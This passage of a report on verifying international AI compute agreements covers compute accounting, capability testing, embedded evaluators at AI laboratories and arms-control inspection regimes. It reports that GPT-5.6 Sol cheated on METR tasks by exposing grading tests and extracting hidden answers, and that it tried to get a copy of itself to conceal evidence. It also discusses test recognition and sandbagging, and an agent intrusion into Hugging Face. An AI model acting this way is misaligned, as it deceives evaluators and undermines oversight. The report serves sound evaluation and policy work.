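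| Whistleblowers | Needs no new technology | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Relatively simple | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but no such version exists yet. They expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The other three layers, which also help search for hidden data centres, could start sooner.

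Several imperfect layers of verification can still be effective if they fail in different ways, as satellite images and electricity records do. But network taps and power sensors may both depend on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a state that compromised the cluster could defeat both. Agreements should therefore include layers that depend on different equipment and different people.

The technical layers also all depend on the chip registry. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents a verification system that existing data centres could adopt. A reader objected that it would still need trusted chip tracking. The author agreed but treated tracking as a separate problem, more political than technical.

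Research on these methods is still early. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods including secure hardware, recomputation and physical sensors. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which specialists try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

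A verifier has to combine evidence from several methods into a conclusion about the whole cluster. Compute accounting is a way to do this, much as nuclear inspectors draw up a material balance. The verifier calculates how many hours the chips were available, subtracts the hours whose use it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm what 95% of those hours were used for, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Inspectors could then rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in that month, but not one of 10^24.

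*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a version for companies that agree to slow AI progress. Each company would keep its chips but use fewer of them for research that makes AI more capable. It would log who used each GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour), when, and on what type of chip. For research, the log would also point to the code and data. For inference, it would identify the model and include a transcript, unless the company had promised a customer not to keep one.

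The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and sort the rest by purpose, using AI systems and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen suggest that it publish the totals every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example of an unrestricted company, 66% of computing power goes to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers, with a further 2% of customer work counted under capabilities because the company trains on it. In their example company that has slowed down, 20% goes to capabilities research and 51% to serving customers.

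The purpose of a computation is harder to verify than whether it is training or inference. A company might run nearly identical experiments to make a model safer or to make it more capable, and a power meter would record the same thing for both. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they cannot draw a crisp line. To check the labels, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their computing use. If 10% of the computing with that label were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it, though a reader would still have to recognise the mistake.

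The rules for counting can also change how companies behave. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding which activities count towards a model's total, and warns against discouraging responsible risk management. For example, if safety tests counted towards a legal threshold, a company close to it would have a reason to do fewer tests.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the limit would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They recommend publishing the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial disclosures. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

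If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the error would equal 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over six months. Accounting this accurate could show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to customers. The auditor would need additional evidence, such as from recomputation, network taps or power meters, to show that the company had not trained one large forbidden model.

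## Can an AI system's capabilities be inspected?

An auditor who has accounted for every chip-hour knows how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. Governments usually care more about the model's abilities. They consider limits on large training runs because a finished model might help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for such abilities, but the results are much harder to interpret than the weight of a can of plutonium.

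### Why a capability is not a quantity

Inspectors could tell SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart at a base because neutrons from the warheads passed through the canister. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model gives off no comparable signal. Even someone who has its weights and code cannot tell from them whether it would escalate a conflict. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer models into understandable parts, but have not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. Evaluators therefore have to give the model tasks and record what it does.

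Capability test results have no agreed unit. The IAEA can say that 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, but nobody has defined a comparable threshold for skill at attacking networks. A score of 60% on one set of tasks cannot be converted into a score on another.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, one of the company's models, did better on simulated computer networks when the harness preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work. The number of tokens a model may use matters too. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, raised the limit for one set of cyberattack tests from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still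 rising at the highest limit. A larger token budget can therefore raise the score itself, whereas spending more on weighing plutonium gives inspectors a more precise figure for the same mass.

A test shows what a system did, which may be less than it can do. If the system succeeds without a shortcut, it has the ability. Failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the evaluators may have used a poor prompt or too small a budget, or the system may have refused the task. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound when more effort would still improve it.

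Evaluators can easily miss rare successes. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 2% of attempts. Evaluators who try 20 times have a 67% chance of seeing no success, but a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average. A government can learn more about the danger from that figure than from the 2% success rate.

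Unlike stealing plutonium, copying a model's files leaves nothing missing. Inspectors could compare hashes to confirm that the model they tested is the one a company is using, but this would not reveal how many copies exist elsewhere. Whoever holds a copy can also train it further or give it better tools, so its abilities may change after the test.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, uses a measure that comes closer to a common unit. Its "time horizon" expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

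chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. The model often cheated, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

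| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, from the same model and answers. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out those four tasks gives 50%, but from only six tasks. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the upper end of the range is about five and a half years of full-time work.

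The right method depends on what the inspector wants to know. METR's standard method suits a measure of software skill, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can write the program. But such a model has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which someone worried about hacking would want to detect.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because the outside measurement had failed, it also had to rely on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

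The problem had also affected an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the results and disallowed successes that came from cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can make a test score too high, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, can make it too low. To sandbag only during tests, a model has to distinguish them from ordinary use. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive in a researcher's test environment and attacks only when it reaches a real target.

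Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It created a situation in which high scores might lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, the reasoning it wrote out before answering showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

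This makes the correct answers weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. It does not show that GPT-5.5 was hiding anything. The 52% figure may also be too low, since a model could recognise a test without writing this down.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 90% of runs when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in 52% of runs, one run has a 43% chance of exposing the misbehaviour, and five independent runs have a 94% chance. But if some feature of the test lets the model recognise it every time, even a thousand runs will expose nothing. Repeating a test helps only if the model sometimes mistakes it for real use, so evaluators need different and more realistic tests.

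In this case, the model's written reasoning gave evaluators a second kind of evidence. METR and Apollo Research have used access to such reasoning in tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. The reasoning could become less useful if developers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, since the models might learn to leave them out. METR praises OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training.

METR also found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In incidents at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says evaluators cannot determine whether a model has learned to avoid detection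 by testing it before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Computation as a stand-in

Because capabilities are hard to measure, many rules use training computation instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and the model's behaviour cannot change it.

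But as researchers find better training methods, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. As War on the Rocks notes, a training run that complies with an agreement may produce a more capable model than the negotiators had in mind. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g every year, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model three years later with 10^25/g³ FLOP.

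| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Computation needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 116 days |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 20 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 hours |

The last column assumes chips running at full speed. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is already too small for analysts to recognise reliably in satellite images. After three years of threefold yearly improvement, the owner of such a site could reach the old capability in less than a week, with less than 4% of the permitted computation. With the full 10^25 FLOP, the owner could match a run 27 times as large by the old methods.

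*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The threefold row is close to the central estimate, and the sixfold row is slightly above the range.

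Their estimate used data on models from 2012 to 2023 and was based on how well the models predicted text. The computation needed for a particular dangerous skill could have fallen faster or more slowly. The estimate also leaves out gains from better harnesses and larger budgets after training, such as the improvement the AI Security Institute found. A threshold on training computation doesn't count these gains either.

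A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but many more companies and universities would then fall under the rule.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. They argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve closer examination, but should not decide from compute alone what safeguards a model needs. The threshold spares most developers from expensive tests, and the tests can then clear large models that turn out to be harmless.

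This is a good defence against the complaint that the threshold catches some harmless models, but a weaker answer to the drift in the table, because nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The filter works best for finding the most advanced models, which still tend to come from the largest training runs. It works less well for an agreement meant to prevent anyone from acquiring a particular capability, since that capability takes less compute to reach every year.

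### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, so an evaluator has to examine the company as well as the model.

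The investigation after the incident showed how much time such work takes. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

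On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised that month to give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's work had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

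According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic hesitates to share model designs because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, the evaluation team works separately from its colleagues. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and other evaluators have less. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had published reviews of two other parts of that report by early November, according to its *Updates*.

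### OpenAI's shorter pilots

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay can stop criminals from exploiting a weakness before the company has repaired it, but it also gives the company some control over when the public learns about it. METR's proposal, published in October, called for timely publication and private interviews with staff.

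OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements, both narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
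|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model designs | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff they talk to | Redactions, and restrictions on what staff tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

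Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. It will check four claims: that training does not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning could not be detected, the evidence for the other three claims would be less convincing.

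thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms for conversations with OpenAI staff, which could matter a great deal. Apollo's evaluators cannot publish something they learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

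Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It may ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The public report must leave out the internal models, but the full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

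Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

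Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce says the same of its own pilot. But even limited access can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. A similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year also uncovered new vulnerabilities.

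### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

These evaluators mostly avoid the problem that the Gujarat trial exposed, where polluters paid their own auditors. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. METR secured about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

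But the companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team. An evaluator that needs access may worry about losing it, even if it takes no money. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on secret information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

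Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners.

Government institutes are less dependent on the companies. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Its specialists found a way to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them to test. But no British law requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the institute still needs the developer's cooperation.

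Anthropic and OpenAI have also made a political commitment to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November pilots support this commitment. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary, so a company that offered its auditors very little would not be breaking the law.

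A statute can close that gap by making audits compulsory. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, but how independent and well informed an auditor is also depends on who appoints the auditor and which models and records the auditor may see. How much the regulator learns depends on whether it receives the full report or only the company's redacted version.

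## What inspection regime for AI compute would states accept?

A government can order a company to admit an auditor, but the United States and China would each have to agree to admit inspectors. An inspection that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons.

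### Reassurance and exposure

Their argument starts with the cost of arming. Two rivals that both build weapons may end up with the same balance of power but less money, so both could gain from an agreement to stop. Each will keep the agreement only if it expects to lose by cheating, so each needs a minimum chance of detecting the other's violations. Satellites and spies may provide that chance. If they do not, the other side has to let inspectors in.

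Inspectors who enter a base to count missiles may also learn how to attack it. A state can safely grant access only up to the point where its rival would gain more by using what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement is possible only if a state can safely grant as much access as its rival needs to check compliance.

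They express the rival's need as an inequality. Leaving out their adjustment for future losses counting less than present ones, a state will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most a cheating state could lose. G is the gain from new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

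With invented values of λ = 10%, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 33%. If new weapons were worth twice as much, it would have to be at least 89%. A state that could safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance of detection could make an agreement in the first case but not in the second.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could increase access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This matters for AI because some leaders expect the winner of the race to gain a lasting advantage. "Whoever wins SI wins," Donald Trump said in November 2026, as quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

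War on the Rocks, by contrast, suggests that the leader in such a race would have no incentive to accept monitoring. The disagreement is about what the weaker side can offer. Coe and Vaynman assume that the rivals can divide whatever they are competing for and that racing wastes resources, so some settlement leaves both better off. A government that expected to win outright at a price it could afford might reject every offer.

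### What happened in earlier arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would also reveal how small its stocks of war material were.

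In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States at first demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials then realised they could not accept such inspections at home. The two sides reached agreement after limiting the most intrusive monitoring to one factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals wanted to hide waste and incompetence more than military secrets. How threatening an inspection seems to a state therefore depends partly on who assesses it.

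These cases fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other explanations are possible. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. Changes in the rockets could also explain it. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, while the rockets that launched spacecraft had become larger and flew from well-known sites, so analysts could tell the two apart more easily. In a book on arms control, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible.

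### Where AI compute fits

The change in the rockets illustrates one of two properties that War on the Rocks takes from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more when the technology is highly integrated.

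| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons show the problem in the last group. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so observers cannot tell a weapon from a repair vehicle by watching its orbit. American officials thought inspections would reveal too much about other military and commercial satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

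Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group and controls on military AI to face insurmountable obstacles. This is a prediction, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, and they deliberately excluded components such as microprocessors. War on the Rocks places AI computing between the extremes. A large cluster of chips is a physical facility with a visible power supply and parts from few suppliers, but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

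How easily inspectors can tell prohibited AI computing from permitted computing depends on what an agreement bans. If it bans military AI, inspectors have to find out what a computation is for, which a power meter cannot show. If it bans every training run above a certain size, they have to tell large training runs, whatever their purpose, from other work, and sensors have already done part of this in tests on single chips. The main difficulty is that the owner of a data centre can switch from answering users to training immediately, whereas a shipyard needs years to build a battleship. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the data centre continuously.

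AI computing is also highly integrated with other military and commercial work, even though a few companies own most of the chips. Inspectors would have few buildings to visit, but each one could hold secrets from many customers. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are usually separate from that other work. In 1967, West German officials worried that international inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they did not raise concerns about losing wider military secrets.

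Governments could make AI data centres more like nuclear plants by confining large training runs to dedicated sites and moving intelligence and military work to other sites that are exempt from inspection. The rival would then worry about the exempt sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accepted a similar gap, since inspectors closely monitored nuclear plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The gap would matter more for AI because an exempt data centre could do the entire forbidden run. The two sides could reduce this risk by limiting how many chips each may send to exempt sites. For example, if training runs above 10^26 FLOP were illegal, 5,000 H100s would need almost eight months to reach that total.

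### Three proposed regimes

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate but leave open what it should enforce.

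| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Who would inspect | What must come first | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement, mainly rules for AI in data centres | On-site inspectors, using a data centre that both sides have verified | Verification devices and the shared data centre | Within a few years, given serious effort |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP and dangerous AI research | Inspectors with continuing access to chips, under a coalition led by the United States and China | Moving chips into monitored facilities | Technically sufficient if adopted today, its authors believe |
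| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Left open | A new international organisation modelled on the OPCW | A worldwide monitoring network | No date |

Harack and colleagues base their conclusions on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They would install simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres and send samples of the work done there to a shared data centre, which would check them without revealing their contents. This would limit what each side learns, but both sides would have to trust the shared data centre. They judge that governments could build and install this equipment in a few years, but only with a major effort that none has started. They are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

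The draft treaty's limits are much lower. Sixteen H100s, the smallest group of chips it would monitor, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would allow existing AI applications to continue. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is the only one of the eight proposals they compared that requires owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors cannot determine what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

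Switching chips off is a major loss for their owner but reveals little, because inspectors do not need to know anything about the work the chips were doing. Other parts of the draft treaty are far more intrusive, such as monitoring where AI researchers work. The paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken the plan and that it does not yet have the political support it needs.

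Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a regime that would rely mainly on a network collecting data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies provide voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member state asked. A sufficiently unusual reading would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

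Reluctance has kept governments from using challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Triggering inspections automatically would avoid this problem, but false alarms would trigger them too. If the network monitored 500 sites, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, there would be an average of 60 unnecessary challenge inspections a year. Members would argue over how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection, because that threshold would determine how often foreign inspectors entered their data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect the rules to need continual revision, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

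### A switch in the rival's hands

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, goes further. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Software on the chips would eventually let either government halt them at any time. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

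Critics called this a plan for global surveillance. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines similarly, by registering and inspecting the factories and pharmacies that handle them, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. Ordinary phones and laptops would stay outside the rules, because training one leading model would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

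The comparison is a good answer to fears that the government would monitor ordinary citizens, but it has little bearing on rivalry between states. American inspectors visit American drug factories, and no foreign government can shut those factories down. Under Plan A, China could halt American data centres, including any that hospitals, banks or the armed forces depended on. A government would have to be confident that its rival would not use this power during a crisis.

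AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simpler methods would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Inspectors would work beside employees, question them, and examine the hardware and research projects. That claim may well be true of declared sites, but research projects are what a government would be most reluctant to show a rival.

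### What would 1,500 inspectors cost?

The INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk factory. The first row of this table assumes the same number at each of 50 AI sites and a cost of $200,000 per inspector. The other rows change one assumption at a time. The totals are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts. The last column compares each total with the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

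| Sites | Cost per inspector | Inspectors | Annual staff cost | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $200,000 | 1,500 | $300 million | 0.04% |
| 50 | $1 million | 1,500 | $1.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | 300,000 | $60 billion | 8% |

The first total is well above the IAEA's safeguards budget but tiny compared with the industry it would cover. Even if inspectors earned as much as senior AI engineers, their pay would still be a small expense. If each works 1,800 hours a year, 30 inspectors can keep about six on site around the clock.

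The number of sites matters much more. Epoch AI's catalogue of 96 large data centres covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so 50 sites would probably leave out more than half. The 10,000 sites in the last row are the low end of the earlier estimate of how many data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. A treaty with very low limits would need inspectors at many of them, unless owners first moved their chips into fewer buildings.

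Staff costs exclude equipment, such as meters, network devices and a shared data centre. They also exclude any slowdown and the damage from leaked secrets, which no one can estimate in advance. If inspections made the new investment 1% less productive, the loss would be equivalent to about $7 billion, or 24 times the inspectors' pay in the first row. Coe and Vaynman treat inspection budgets as negligible beside the cost of arming or war, and the first row supports this. Governments are more likely to reject inspections because of the information they reveal than because of inspectors' pay.

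### What compliance data can reveal

A further objection, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, is that software that can find a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can find other patterns too. A series of reports on total chip use may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival that combined these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers might work out when the next model will be ready.

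If a company reports its total computation every day, and the total rises steadily for ten days, stays flat for four and then rises again, a rival can see that something interrupted the work, even though no report describes the model. The rival can also keep the reports and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so a state has to consider inferences that nobody can make yet.

Better analysis thus helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also makes secrets harder to protect. War on the Rocks predicts that politics will make this problem worse. Hiding more data leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which exposes more secrets.

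Inspectors could collect less data. A monthly total would hide the four-day interruption, but it would also delay detection of a violation, perhaps until a large training run had finished. Alternatively, the system could have what War on the Rocks calls "filterability". The equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. An information barrier for warheads works on this principle. War on the Rocks concedes that no one yet knows whether filterability can work for AI computing against a determined state.

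The parties could also give the data to an independent organisation that reports only violations. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the organisation to report what it found and to keep spies out. The United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

The objection that inspections expose secrets is stronger the more an inspection adds to what a rival already knows. Inspections may add less in the United States, where companies publish a great deal about their data centres, than in China. During the Cold War, the more open United States favoured inspections and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. Among the designs, the objection is most serious for the Uppsala proposal, with its constant stream of data, and least serious where inspectors only have to confirm that chips are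 switched off.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have announced nothing that would require inspectors. In November 2024, they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on that agreement with talks about other military uses of AI. It also finds that the two governments disagree about the role of the United Nations, which would complicate any inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

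China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on talks held during trade consultations in September. Later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune ran the headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

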